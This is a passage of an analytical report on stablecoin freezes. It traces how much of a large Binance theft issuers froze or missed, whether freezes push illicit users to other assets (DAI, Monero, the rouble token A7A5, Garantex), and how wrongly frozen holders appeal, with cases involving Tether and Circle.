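The remaining steps are noticing the theft and deciding what to freeze. The first XRP left Binance 15 minutes before the first stablecoins did. If Binance had noticed immediately and guessed that its other wallets were at risk, it could have asked Tether and Circle to freeze Binance's own hot wallets. A freeze before the stablecoins left would have stopped the thieves from taking any USDT or USDC. Customers could not have withdrawn those tokens either, but Binance stopped withdrawals that evening anyway.

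It would have been hard for Binance to interpret a large XRP transfer correctly, reach two companies and prove that the request really came from Binance, all within 15 minutes. This would be easier if an exchange registered its wallets with the issuer in advance and agreed on how to authenticate an emergency request.

Binance took almost four hours after the main theft to remove the thieves' access, at 00:10. Until then, they could still take new deposits from the wallet they had emptied, and they did so at 20:41, 21:04, 22:39 and 23:56, among other times. An issuer's freeze does not remove this kind of access, but it can limit the damage. For example, if the thieves had sent newly deposited USDT to an address that Tether had already frozen, it would have been stuck there.

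### What the thieves got out first

Two conversions of USDT made up $668 million, or 85%, of the $786 million that the thieves converted before the first freezes. On Ethereum they exchanged 434 million USDT for 160,451 ether, and on Tron they exchanged 234 million USDT for 638 million TRX, Tron's native coin.

$786 million over 40 minutes averages about $20 million a minute. If Tether and Circle had acted ten minutes earlier, they might have saved about $200 million, at least 20,000 times what the median freeze catches. The saving could have been larger, because Head Topics reports that the thieves began selling aggressively within about half an hour, and a late start means they sold faster than average towards the end.

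The formula also gives a rough estimate of the effect of a slower response. The thieves took about $3.5 billion in stablecoins, counting both the frozen and the converted funds. At $20 million a minute, they would have converted all of it in just under three hours. A delay of 5.3 hours would therefore have left almost nothing to freeze, provided the thieves had kept finding buyers.

But they were already running short of good offers. According to Elliptic, they sold USDT on Ethereum at 12 to 26% below the market price. Luca Parlamento of D2 Finance, a firm that traded against them, told the outlet that they paid an average of about $2,657 for ether on exchanges that run as programs on the blockchain, when it cost about $2,300 elsewhere. At that average, a million dollars in USDT bought 376 ether worth about $866,000, a loss of 13%. At times they paid more than $3,000 per ether.

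The thieves lost a somewhat smaller share of what they spent on TRX, about 10%, because they paid about 36.7 cents per TRX when the wider market price was near 33 cents. Their buying pushed the price in the main trading pool as much as 18% above the market, and the gap took roughly ten hours to disappear.

The data firm Bitquery estimates that hasty trading cost the thieves about $119 million, or about 15% of the $786 million, although its figure may include other trades. Accepting that loss was rational, since 85 cents in ether is worth much more to a thief than a frozen dollar. The threat of a freeze therefore costs thieves money even when the freeze comes too late. Binance did not benefit, because the $119 million went to the traders and bots on the other side of the trades.

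When thieves sell in a hurry, they also spread the stolen USDT among more people. In this case, a late freeze could have locked USDT held by D2 Finance or by an ordinary user who happened to sell ether to the thieves.

### Stolen USDT in a shared pool

The thieves also deposited 59.9 million USDT in the lending service Aave and borrowed 19,762 ether (worth about $44 million) against it. The USDT was then in a shared pool, so Tether could no longer freeze it by freezing the thieves' address, and Tether cannot freeze ether.

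Freezing the whole pool would have locked up every other depositor's USDT for the sake of $60 million. Aave itself stopped activity in the affected markets as a precaution and later reopened them.

If the thieves never repay the loan, they have in effect sold 59.9 million USDT for $44 million in ether, a discount of about 27%. That is slightly worse than the worst of their ordinary sales. The deposit was less than 2% of the stablecoins they took, so most of the money that escaped did so by ordinary exchange. The deposit matters mainly as a precedent, because a faster freeze by Tether would not help once the money is in a pool.

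Aave's other depositors have lost nothing so far because the collateral is worth more than the loan. They could lose money if ether rose above about $3,000, because the debt would then exceed the collateral, though someone would normally repay the loan and take the collateral before then. Ether's price has fallen since the theft, which makes the loan safer for Aave.

### Frozen and unfrozen, by type of asset

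Once the issuers had acted, what happened to each part of the haul depended mostly on what kind of asset it was.

| Asset | Result | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | Issuers froze them | About $2.67 billion |
| Stablecoins | Thieves converted them before the first freezes | About $786 million |
| Ether and ARB on Arbitrum | The network's Security Council froze them | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together roughly $30 million |
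| Bitcoin | Nobody could freeze it | 18,270 bitcoin, $1.47 billion when stolen |
| XRP and SOL | Nobody froze them | About $392 million when stolen |
| Ether on Ethereum | Nobody could freeze it | 200,630 ether, about $450 million when stolen |

Going by the first two rows, the issuers froze about 77% of the stolen stablecoins by value. This is the best measure of how well the freeze worked, because it excludes coins that no issuer could have frozen. The figure could be slightly too high if the thieves converted more stablecoins between the first and later freezes.

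IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* lists the early freezes. Tether said it had frozen more than $1.57 billion in USDT, and Circle had frozen more than $800 million in USDC. World Liberty Financial, which is associated with the Trump family, reportedly froze about $27 million of its stablecoin, USD1. Ripple also froze some of its stablecoin, RLUSD, but only after the thieves had sold $48 million of it.

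On Tron, the thieves took 612.7 million USDT and converted 234 million before Tether froze the remaining 378.7 million, or 62%, in two of their wallets. On Ethereum, Tether froze a larger share, roughly 70%, perhaps because the thieves had much more USDT to sell there.

The stolen bitcoin, worth $1.47 billion, could not be frozen however quickly anyone acted, because bitcoin has no issuer. Anyone could see that the money was not moving. On 1 November, three days after the theft, all 18,270 bitcoin were still at the 19 addresses on the FBI's list, according to The Block. An issuer with a freeze command would have had plenty of time to use it.

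Arbitrum's intervention is an exception to the rule that nobody can freeze ether. Arbitrum is a network that runs on top of Ethereum, and its Security Council, a small elected body, has emergency powers over the network's software. The council could block the stolen ether and ARB, Arbitrum's own token, because they were on Arbitrum. It had no such power over ether on Ethereum itself. The blocked assets were only about 1% of the total value frozen, but Tether and Circle could not have frozen them.

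### Why the totals do not match

Published estimates of the theft and the freezes differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Stolen | Frozen | Still out of issuers' reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | About $6.3 billion | About $3 billion | No figure |
| TRM | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | About $2.4 billion |
| Elliptic, 1 November | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | About $3.25 billion |
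| US Justice Department, November | About $6 billion | More than $2.7 billion | No figure |

The estimates of the amount stolen are close. TRM counted ten blockchains and Elliptic eleven. The extra one may be NEAR, which Elliptic mentions but TRM's breakdown omits. Elliptic also counted 18,327 bitcoin, 57 more than TRM, a difference of nearly $5 million. Binance gave a rounded estimate. Prices also moved during the evening, so two companies could value the same coins differently.

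The frozen totals are even closer for stablecoins alone. Elliptic says stablecoins made up 94% of its $2.85 billion, or about $2.68 billion, and TRM's figure is $2.67 billion. They differ mainly over other assets, where TRM counts only Arbitrum's intervention and Elliptic counts about $170 million that companies or authorities had "frozen or seized". Binance's figure of about $3 billion may be a rounded version of Elliptic's, or the exchange may know of freezes that neither Elliptic nor TRM could verify.

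TRM and Elliptic disagree most about how much was in coins that no issuer could freeze. TRM's $2.4 billion covers only bitcoin and ether, while Elliptic also includes XRP and other such coins, including TRX. Neither figure is wrong, but TRM's $2.7 billion and $2.4 billion add up to over $1.2 billion less than the $6.36 billion total. Much of the difference is in coins TRM left out.

Prosecutors' filings in November put the USDC frozen by Circle at about $1.17 billion, up from "more than $800 million" in the first press reports. Those reports may have counted only the largest addresses, since the thieves took 823 million USDC from a single Binance wallet. TRM's total also suggests that Circle had frozen more than first reported. Subtracting Tether's $1.57 billion and World Liberty's $27 million from it leaves about $1.07 billion for Circle and Ripple together, and Ripple's stablecoin is much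 smaller than Circle's.

### The position at the end of November

The amount frozen hardly changed after the first weekend. Elliptic's total was $2.85 billion on 1 November, and UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack* reports the same total in the company's late-November figures. About two thirds of the frozen stablecoins were frozen within an hour of the first outflow. Investigators later identified thousands more addresses, but those held coins that no issuer controls, so finding them did not lead to any more large freezes.

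The value of what the thieves still held appears to have fallen by about $900 million over the same period. Elliptic found about $3.25 billion in unfreezable assets on 1 November, $3.11 billion on 6 November, and about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft on 20 November. Most of the difference came from falling prices rather than from the thieves cashing out. Bitcoin fell 22%, from about $80,500 when the thieves took it to $62,753 on 18 November, according to the price table in The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and ether fell by about as much. A 22% fall would take about $700 million off the $3.25 billion.

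The other $200 million or so could be trading losses, money that Elliptic had lost track of, or cash. Elliptic saw little evidence that the thieves had cashed out much of it, and thought they probably still controlled most of it.

In the first days, the thieves made payments from their main Tron wallet for 31 hours with no pause longer than 46 minutes. Elliptic thinks people made the decisions and ordinary scripts did the repetitive work, though some people suspected AI agents. Either way, an issuer that staffs its freeze desk only during office hours would be at a disadvantage.

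Courts have since backed many of the freezes with legal orders. Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половину активів, викрадених під час хакерської атаки на Binance, вдалося заморозити* reports that the US Justice Department obtained authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion. On 18 November Binance announced that a court in Abu Dhabi had issued a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion against the unknown attackers. That is more than the total stolen, but it is the amount the order covers, not the amount recovered.

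The order stops the thieves from moving their assets at an exchange, if the exchange obeys. It cannot stop them from sending bitcoin from their own wallets, and North Korean hackers have little reason to obey an Abu Dhabi court. The order is mainly useful for recovering assets that companies have already frozen, because Binance says some of them will return the money only under a formal court order. The court was due to consider on 1 December whether to order the transfer of assets that 18 companies had frozen.

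Binance's customers did not have to wait for any of this, because the exchange set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds and reserves to cover the loss. By 6 November it had replaced nearly all the stolen assets. Customers still withdrew about $5 billion after the theft, out of the $162.8 billion that Binance reported holding for them in 2025.

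## What moves to other assets when a stablecoin can be frozen

The Binance thieves converted about $786 million in stablecoins into coins that no issuer could freeze. Critics of freezing often argue that everyone with something to hide will eventually do the same, and that the crime will continue. How far this is true depends on how well the other assets suit each user's needs. A thief protecting one balance for one night has different needs from an exchange that makes thousands of payments a day.

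### The alternatives and who can still stop them

Every alternative takes away somebody's power to stop a payment, and every one makes the money less useful in some way.

| Alternative | Who can still stop it | Price | Acceptance and depth of market | Cost of switching | At the cash-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's stablecoin | Its issuer | Stable in its own currency | Good for the largest, poor for the rest | Usually low | An exchange can refuse the token or the customer |
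| DAI or USDS | For DAI, nobody directly, but others can freeze part of its backing | Usually close to a dollar | Far smaller than USDT or USDC | Low for modest sums | The same |
| Native coin, such as bitcoin or ether | Exchanges, and on a few networks the operators | Volatile | Deep markets, but few people set prices in it | Well under 1% with time to spare, over 10% in a hurry | The public ledger shows where it came from |
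| Privacy coin, such as Monero | Exchanges that refuse to trade it | Volatile | Thin | High for large sums | Many exchanges will not take it |
| Prepaid credit or netted debts | Whoever keeps the accounts | As agreed | Only among the people who take part | The operator's fee | Somebody still has to pay out |

Exchanging USDT for another company's stablecoin only changes which company can freeze the holder's tokens. After the Binance theft, World Liberty Financial and Ripple both froze some of the tokens they had issued, so most other dollar stablecoins offer little protection. The holder is safer only if the new issuer is out of reach of the authorities the holder fears.

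Bitcoin and ether have the deepest markets of the coins without an issuer, but their holders give up a stable price. Bitcoin fell 22% in the three weeks after the theft, more than the roughly 15% the thieves lost by trading in a hurry. The coins' past transactions also remain traceable. *An approach to anti-money laundering compliance for cryptoassets* (Bank for International Settlements, 2025) proposes scoring each balance by its likely links to crime when it enters the banking system. Under such a scheme, a thief could hold stolen ether for years and still be unable to sell it to a regulated exchange.

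Monero hides the sender, the recipient and the amount, so there is no transaction history to score. Many exchanges have dropped it for that reason, including Binance in February 2024, and the remaining market is thin. In April 2025 someone exchanged about $330 million in stolen bitcoin for Monero, according to ZachXBT, and Monero's price briefly rose by about half. A buyer who moves the price that far pays much more than the original price for most of what he buys, and pushes the price down when he sells.

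People can also keep payments off the blockchain. With prepaid credit, a customer pays a service once and then spends the balance within the service's private accounts. With netting, two parties record what they owe each other and pay only the difference. If one broker owes another $1 million and is owed $950,000, only $50,000 has to cross the blockchain, and an issuer could freeze no more than that. But each broker has to trust the other to pay, and police can seize the accounts.

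TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) describes brokers who take stolen coins from North Korean hackers and settle with them off the blockchain. TRM also estimates that Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks grew from about $123 million in 2020 to over $103 billion in 2025. These networks still handle large volumes of stablecoins, so their private accounts seem to supplement freezable tokens more than replace them.

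### DAI, USDS and their freezable reserves

DAI is a dollar stablecoin run by a protocol instead of a company. The protocol, MakerDAO, became Sky in 2024 and added a second token, USDS, which holders can exchange one for one with DAI. A user can create DAI by locking up collateral such as ether and borrowing less than the collateral is worth. DAI's contract has no blacklist, and nobody can replace its code. USDS also launched without a freeze function, but its code can be replaced, so the people who vote on the protocol's rules could add one.

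The protocol keeps DAI near a dollar partly by exchanging it one for one with USDC. It holds that USDC at an ordinary address that Circle can freeze. DAI would still move after such a freeze, but each token would have less collateral backing it and would probably trade below a dollar. Something similar happened in March 2023, when part of Circle's reserve was stuck in a failed bank. USDC traded below a dollar for a few days, and DAI fell with it to around 90 cents.

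When OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022, USDC backed roughly half of all DAI. Circle froze the listed addresses, which alarmed members of MakerDAO, the protocol that issues DAI. Its co-founder, Rune Christensen, suggested getting rid of the USDC even if DAI's price then drifted away from one dollar. The members did not get rid of all of it, but over the following year the protocol moved much of its reserve into US government bonds.

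This looks like displacement, but the protocol also had a financial reason to buy bonds, because US interest rates were rising quickly and the bonds paid interest that idle USDC did not. The authorities could still reach the reserve, because a company or trust has to hold the bonds and a court can give orders to the holder.

Few users have moved from stablecoins backed by ordinary currency to other designs. Crystal Intelligence, a blockchain analytics company, says criminals often exchange USDT for DAI to avoid seizure. But *Stablecoin Markets and Mitigating Illicit Finance* (2025) put currency-backed stablecoins at 94% of the market almost three years after the Tornado Cash freeze, with DAI, USDS and all other designs making up the remaining 6%.

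Large protocols also kept using tokens that an issuer can freeze. Aave was still accepting USDT deposits when the Binance thieves arrived. After it was robbed, Drift switched from USDC to USDT, whose issuer freezes tokens more readily, although Tether was also paying for much of Drift's recovery. A business that worries more about thieves than about the police may prefer a freezable token.

### Four claims behind the displacement argument

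The argument that freezing only displaces activity works if all of these claims are true:

1. Holders can get out before the freeze arrives.
2. Another asset does the same job at a cost worth paying.
3. Payments move to the new asset along with the balances, and stay there.
4. The switch costs wrongdoers so little that they do as much harm as before.

By BlockSec's count, the holders of more than half the blacklisted USDT addresses moved most of their money out before the freeze. But a holder can do this just by sending USDT to a new address, which costs almost nothing and leaves the money in a token that Tether can still freeze. The figure is therefore evidence that people avoid particular freezes, but little evidence of whether they abandon the token.

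### Switching once and switching every day

Whether another asset is worth the cost depends on how often the user has to convert. Griffin and Mei's *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* traces the proceeds of "pig butchering" scams, in which criminals befriend victims online and lure them into fake investments. The scammers moved about $27.8 billion a year into suspicious exchange accounts between 2021 and 2023 and paid about 0.33% in transaction fees. The Binance thieves, who had only minutes, lost about 13% when they bought ether.

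Take 0.33% as the cost of one conversion. If a freeze would cost the holder the whole balance, converting pays off when:

chance of a freeze > cost of converting

Converting $1 million in USDT would cost $3,300, which is worthwhile if the chance of a freeze is above about 1 in 300. At a cost of 13%, the chance has to be above about 1 in 8, as it surely was for the Binance thieves.

The calculation is very different for a trading company whose customers pay in USDT and whose suppliers want USDT. If it keeps its $1 million in ether in between, and the money turns over once a week, it converts twice a week and pays about $343,000 a year in fees, before any loss from a fall in ether's price. This would be worthwhile only if the company expected to lose more than a third of its money to freezes each year. It could avoid the fees by persuading its customers and suppliers to use ether too, but then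 all of them would bear the price swings.

Thieves with a single haul tend to convert stablecoins into other assets. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) traces 1,832 payments of more than $1,000 from a scam in which victims copy a lookalike address from their transaction history and pay the scammer by mistake. Victims lost $61.6 million in USDT, $20.1 million in USDC and $12.2 million in ether. Ether made up the largest share of the money that could be traced leaving the scammers' networks, at $47.7 million.

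Fear of a freeze is only one explanation for the swaps into ether. Some of the scammers were sending funds to Tornado Cash, where most of the money is in ether, so they needed ether anyway. About 80% of the money this group took from victims was in USDT or USDC.

The pig-butchering gangs, which run more like businesses, mostly stayed in USDT. Griffin and Mei found that their money left Ethereum mainly in that token, through large but less transparent exchanges. The data end in 2023, and Tether changed its policy on sanctioned wallets only in December of that year, so the gangs had less to fear from a freeze then than they would now.

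### Garantex and the rouble stablecoin

OFAC designated the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, and a freeze followed almost three years later, which makes the exchange a good test of whether payments follow the balances. Its average monthly inflows more than doubled after the designation, according to Chainalysis data in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Davis Center's *Blockchain Statecraft* puts its total transactions between the designation and March 2025 at over $60 billion. According to the exchange's own account in The Insider, USDT was the coin its users wanted most.

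Tether froze the operating wallets of the exchange Garantex on 4 March 2025, according to Global Ledger, a company that traces money on blockchains. Published estimates of the amount frozen range from $23 million to $28 million. Garantex suspended all services, including withdrawals, two days after the freeze, according to Invezz's *Tether freezes $28M USDT on Garantex, forcing the exchange to halt services* (2025).

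Garantex processed over $14.5 billion in 2024, or about $40 million a day, so Tether froze less than one day's turnover. An exchange needs only a modest stock of tokens to pay its customers, but it cannot operate without one. US, German and Finnish authorities also disrupted the exchange and seized its web domain on 6 March, the day it stopped operating, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

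Garantex already held another stablecoin, A7A5, when Tether froze its operating wallets. A7A5 tracks the Russian rouble and is issued by Old Vector, a Kyrgyz company. Between 8 February and 1 March, Garantex moved about 1.78 billion units of A7A5, worth roughly $20 million, into a single wallet. Tether's freeze did not block transfers of A7A5, so Garantex was able to withdraw it from the operating wallets after the freeze.

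Former Garantex officers then opened a successor exchange, Grinex. According to the US Treasury, as reported in Finance Magnates' *US Sanctions Russia's Crypto Exchange, Executives Over $100 Million in Illicit Transactions*, they used A7A5 to let Garantex customers recover their frozen funds. The freeze therefore mostly delayed those customers' access to their money.

A7A5 grew very quickly, and TRM Labs puts its 2025 volume at over $72 billion. TRM thinks about 34% of that was wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Even without that third, the volume is more than three times what the exchange Garantex processed in 2024, so it cannot all be business that moved over from Garantex. TRM connects the token with A7, a Kremlin-backed network that handles payments for trade under sanctions.

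Garantex was collecting A7A5 weeks before the March freeze, so the freeze did not prompt the token's creation or the exchange's interest in it. Fear of such a freeze may have led to both, since TRM describes A7A5 as part of a wider Russian effort to depend less on dollar-backed tokens.

Grinex soon went back to USDT. Global Ledger counted over 41.7 million USDT coming into Grinex while it was still transferring balances from the old exchange. TRM found that USDT remained the main asset for Russia's cross-border payments in 2025, while A7A5 was mostly used to settle debts between companies in the same evasion network and their trade partners. USDT presumably kept its lead because foreign suppliers, such as those in China, have more use for dollars than for roubles.

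Using A7A5 has also become riskier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department of the Treasury imposed sanctions on Garantex*, OFAC designated Grinex, A7 and Old Vector in August 2025. The EU later prohibited all transactions in A7A5. In PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*, Eric Jardine, head of research at Chainalysis, says that merely receiving A7A5 is now a sanctions violation. An A7A5 holder has to find a buyer who does not care about Western sanctions, while someone who holds USDT at an unlisted address can still hope to sell it on an ordinary exchange.

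### Which assets illicit users hold

Chainalysis's figures show that stablecoins' share of illicit volume has risen, whereas it should be falling if freezes were driving criminals out of stablecoins. *Stablecoins Now Handle 84% Of Illegal Crypto Activity, Dwarfing Bitcoin* gives the share as 15% in 2020, when bitcoin had about 70%. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* puts it at 63% for 2024, and by 2025 it had reached 84%.

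The latest figure is misleading as evidence about freezes because it includes A7A5, a stablecoin that neither Tether nor Circle controls. *Illicit Crypto Hits All-Time High $154B; Stablecoins Lead at 84%* (Kim, 2026) reports $93 billion in A7A5 volume for the year. Subtracting that amount gives a rough idea of what happened to the other stablecoins.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit volume | About $59 billion | $154 billion |
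| Stablecoins | About $37 billion (63%) | About $129 billion (84%) |
| A7A5 | None | $93 billion |
| Stablecoins other than A7A5 | About $37 billion | About $36 billion |

Illicit users moved about as much money in stablecoins other than A7A5 in 2025 as in 2024, although Tether froze more than 4,000 addresses in between. With A7A5 also excluded from total illicit volume, the stablecoin share was about 60%, close to the 63% of the year before. The estimate assumes that Chainalysis counted all A7A5 volume as illicit. The 2024 column also combines the 63% share with a total that Chainalysis has since revised upwards, so a difference of a few billion dollars isn't meaningful.

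Stablecoins other than A7A5, however, fell from 63% of all illicit volume to under a quarter. Whether this is displacement depends on what the Russian companies would have used otherwise. Some might have paid in USDT, but much of the trade might not have used a blockchain at all.

Sanctioned groups have the most reason to expect a freeze, but according to TRM, they received nearly 95% of their $93 billion in 2025 in stablecoins. A7A5 accounted for $72 billion of the total. Roughly three quarters of the remaining $21 billion was therefore in other stablecoins, probably mostly USDT. TRM also found that illicit users in Iran sometimes moved money through other assets but kept returning to USDT. The addresses that OFAC attributes to Iran's central bank still held $344 million in USDT when Tether froze them in April 2026.

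Jardine argues that criminals, like everyone else, use stablecoins because the price is stable and other people accept them. The risk of a freeze may also be tolerable. Tether froze $1.26 billion in 2025. If all of it had come from the $36 billion above, illicit users would have lost about 3.5% of what they moved. That is ten times the cost of one conversion, but someone who makes weekly payments would have to pay that cost many times a year. Most users also lost far less than the average, since a few large addresses held most of the frozen money.

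Sanctioned groups changed where they trade. According to TRM, their flows to and from centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30% between 2024 and 2025, while those to and from decentralised services and services that do not check customers' identities rose by over 200%. TRM lists the risk of a freeze as one likely reason, along with better screening by the exchanges. Many of these users apparently found it easier to change exchanges than to give up the dollar stablecoin.

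### What enforcement costs criminals

Displacement can still be worthwhile if it makes crime more expensive. John Griffin, Kevin Mei and Z. Wang concluded in a 2025 paper, *Are Crypto Anti-Money Laundering Policies Effective?*, that freezes and enforcement "have been costly to criminals", as quoted in DL News' *Market structure bill risks creating an ‘illicit finance superhighway’ for DeFi*. They found that monthly volume on Tornado Cash fell by 60% after the designation.

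Griffin and Mei's work also shows criminals moving from mixers to decentralised exchanges and to bridges between blockchains, according to *StableAML* (Juvinski, Li and Brini, 2026). Griffin has a commercial interest in the subject, which he discloses in that work. He owns a firm that investigates financial fraud and recovers money for clients, including in cryptocurrency cases.

The 60% fall is weaker evidence that the sanctions hindered criminals than it seems. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Crypto privacy after sanctions* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that about 70% of the mixer's volume before the sanctions was not illicit. If monthly volume was $100 million, about $70 million came from lawful users and $30 million from criminals. A 60% fall would leave $40 million, enough for all of the criminals' money and $10 million from lawful users. The whole fall could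 therefore have come from lawful users leaving. Attackers certainly kept using the mixer, Tornado Cash, which another study cited by the school found in 78% of Ethereum security incidents up to mid-2025.

But the criminals who stayed had fewer deposits to hide among. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) shows that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of their locked value within 18 months.

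By 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers, according to the Cambridge school. Decentralised exchanges and bridges usually leave public records of transfers that a mixer would obscure, which should help investigators. But Juvinski and colleagues say that criminals have also responded to freezes by sending money through more intermediate addresses and services, which often makes it harder to trace.

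## Wrong freezes, appeals and lifting a freeze

A freeze can affect people who have done nothing wrong, and it lasts until the issuer lifts it. How soon that happens depends on whether the holder can find out why the issuer froze the address and on who can change the decision.

### Finding out why, and whom to ask

Holders often learn of a freeze when a transfer fails. The contract's public log records when the freeze happened but not why. A holder can search sanctions lists and court filings for the address. If it appears in neither, the freeze probably came from a police request or from Tether's own monitoring, and the holder has to ask Tether which it was.

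Who can lift the freeze depends on who initiated it. If Tether acted on its own judgement, EMM Legal advises the holder to send it proof of where the money came from, what the payments were for and who owns the account. The holder also has to show that they only dealt with a suspicious address and took no part in the crime. If the police asked for the freeze, the holder has to convince the investigators, who may be in another country.

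A holder who can't get Tether to lift a freeze can sue the company or, in the United States, claim the money as an innocent owner in a forfeiture case, according to BlockSec. Innocent owners include people who paid for property without knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a crime. This defence is available only once prosecutors have started a case, so someone whose address Tether froze on its own initiative may have no case to join.

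The holder also has to hurry, because Tether may destroy the tokens. A court can order Tether not to, but EMM Legal warns that Tether can act faster than any court. Once the tokens are destroyed, the holder can only claim compensation, which is harder to win.

Circle usually freezes an address because a court has ordered it to, so the holder's best way to get the freeze lifted is normally through that court. According to CryptoSlate, Circle lifts a freeze only after formal confirmation that the legal duty or security threat behind it no longer applies.

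### Released, left frozen or destroyed

BlockSec followed the 4,163 addresses where Tether froze USDT in 2025. By the end of the year, Tether had released 150 of them, or 3.6%. The rest were still on the blacklist, and Tether had destroyed the tokens at some of them.

BlockSec also counts 383 removals in 2025. These include 231 addresses that Tether had frozen before 2025 and the 150 frozen during the year. The remaining two may be the Tron addresses that Tether released and then froze again in 2025. Because the 383 removals include releases of older freezes, dividing them by the 4,163 new freezes, which gives 9.2%, does not show the share of new freezes that were released.

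The 3.6% covers only releases up to 31 December, so an address frozen in December had less than a month to be released. The 231 older releases show that some addresses come off the list much later. EMM Legal's guide is therefore wrong that only 3.6% of addresses have "ever" been removed.

Addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025 stayed frozen for a median of 18.2 days and an average of 55.4 days, with the longest freeze lasting 278 days. These figures are probably too low for releases in general, because they exclude addresses frozen in 2025 but released after the year ended.

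Tether froze $1.26 billion in USDT in 2025 and destroyed $698 million. The amount destroyed equals 55.6% of the amount frozen, but it includes tokens frozen in earlier years. In June alone, Tether destroyed $239 million, about a third of the $698 million. That same month, US prosecutors filed a claim to about $225 million in USDT from an investigation that had begun around 2023. That money probably makes up most of the June figure, so much of what Tether destroyed that month may have been frozen long before 2025.

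### Why 3.6% is not an error rate

Most holders of frozen addresses may never have asked for a release. When Tether froze them, 1,404 of the addresses were empty and another 437 held less than $1,000, which is too little to pay for much legal help. Together these make up 44% of all frozen addresses. Scammers also have little reason to send Tether their passports and bank records. Even if all 150 releases were among the addresses that held money, only 5.4% of those addresses would have been released.

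An issuer may lift a correct freeze once it is no longer needed, so a release does not prove that the freeze was a mistake. In August 2021, for example, Tether froze 33.4 million USDT after a theft from Poly Network, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. It released the tokens to Poly Network fifteen days later, after the attacker had returned everything else. BlockSec thinks many of the freezes that were quickly lifted in 2025 were either mistakes or temporary holds for an investigation, but it cannot tell how many were of each kind.

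The 3.6% figure could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes or that it rarely corrects them. To show which is true, Tether would have to publish how many holders asked for a release, how many succeeded and why. Without that information, the figure mainly shows that a holder should not expect an early release.

### Sixteen business wallets in a sealed case

In March 2026 Circle froze 16 business wallets because of a civil case in a US court. The wallets belonged to exchanges, casinos and currency-trading services, and one handled transfers for the bridge to the Internet Computer. ZachXBT, the investigator who also criticised Circle over Drift, said the businesses did not appear to be connected with one another.

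This freeze of 16 addresses was large by Circle's standards. BlockSec counts 372 addresses that Circle froze between 2023 and 2025, an average of about 16 every seven weeks.

Circle says it follows valid court orders and does not choose the targets. But the case was sealed, so the public could not see the evidence, and the businesses had little chance to explain what their wallets were for. A judge who hears from only one side may not know that an address belongs to a working business or holds its customers' money. Circle could have objected on the businesses' behalf, since it reserves the right to do so for addresses that hold a platform's mixed funds, but it is unclear whether it did.

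By early April Circle had unfrozen at least one of the wallets, which belonged to Goated.com, possibly because the order was too broad or because the claimant and the company reached an agreement. The status of the other 15 is less clear. Anyone can check on the blockchain whether they are still frozen, but not what the court decided about them.

### Two Thai businessmen sue Tether

On 30 October 2025 Tether froze ten Ethereum addresses holding about 42.4 million USDT. Two Thai businessmen, Nutthawat Rukthammachalern and Natthawat Kasamvilas, say the money is theirs. They sued Tether in a federal court in New York on 31 August 2026, according to Exame's *Tether é processada após bloquear US$ 42 milhões em USDT de empresários* (2026).

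The plaintiffs say Tether acted on an informal request from an agent of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a US federal agency, without a warrant or court order. When they contacted Tether two days later, it referred them to the agent and, by their account, gave no legal basis for the freeze. A judge in North Carolina issued a seizure warrant on 19 February 2026, 112 days after the freeze. The warrant ordered Tether to destroy the tokens and reissue them to the government.

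The plaintiffs mainly argue that they bought the USDT from other people, never had an account with Tether and never accepted its terms of service. If the court agrees, the terms could not justify the freeze, and Tether would need another legal ground for the 112 days before the warrant. Most USDT holders are in the same position, so a ruling for the plaintiffs could affect far more than these ten addresses.

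Tether calls the suit "baseless" and an attempt to interfere with its work for law enforcement, according to CryptoPotato's *Two Thai Businessmen Sue Tether Over $42.4M USDT Freeze*. The government links the money to a pig-butchering scam. One of the wallets, which held about $26.1 million, had already come up in the HSI investigation as a place where scammers collected money before moving it on.

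CryptoPotato adds that the plaintiffs do not dispute this link. Exame is more careful and says only that they do not dispute that the government regards the coins as scam proceeds. They could still argue that the government is wrong. They have also asked the North Carolina court to return the money, which suggests that they contest the seizure.

The plaintiffs want the New York court to lift the freeze and stop Tether from destroying the tokens, but it may be too late. Five days after the warrant, prosecutors announced the seizure of $61 million in USDT and thanked Tether for transferring it. If that sum included the 42.4 million USDT, the original tokens no longer exist, and the dispute is now about compensation and the replacement tokens.

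As of early September, Tether had not filed its answer in New York, and the North Carolina court had not ruled on the plaintiffs' 31 July request for the money. The suit could succeed on the 112 days even if the money came from a scam, because a later warrant does not necessarily make an earlier freeze lawful.

### Circle and the Wisconsin warrant

Circle's dispute in Wisconsin is about returning money that everyone agrees was stolen. In 2025 a stranger calling herself Lenora texted a man in Walworth County, convinced him that they were in a relationship, and persuaded him to invest his savings through her. He lost about 381,000 USDC, which Circle froze that August under a court order.

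In early December a judge ordered Circle to cancel the tokens and reissue them to the county sheriff. Circle did not comply, and prosecutors charged it in April 2026, according to Protos' *Circle’s refusal to ‘burn and reissue’ stolen USDC angers prosecutors, report*. In July Circle asked the court to dismiss the charge. It disputed the court's jurisdiction and said it lacked the technical ability to comply. It also said that prosecutors had ignored its attempts to find another way to compensate the victim.

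The technical argument holds for USDC's current design. But Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces stolen cryptocurrency for Cryptoforensic Investigators, told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Circle did not answer ICIJ's question about this. By then Tether had, by its own count, reissued $1.1 billion in tokens obtained through crime.

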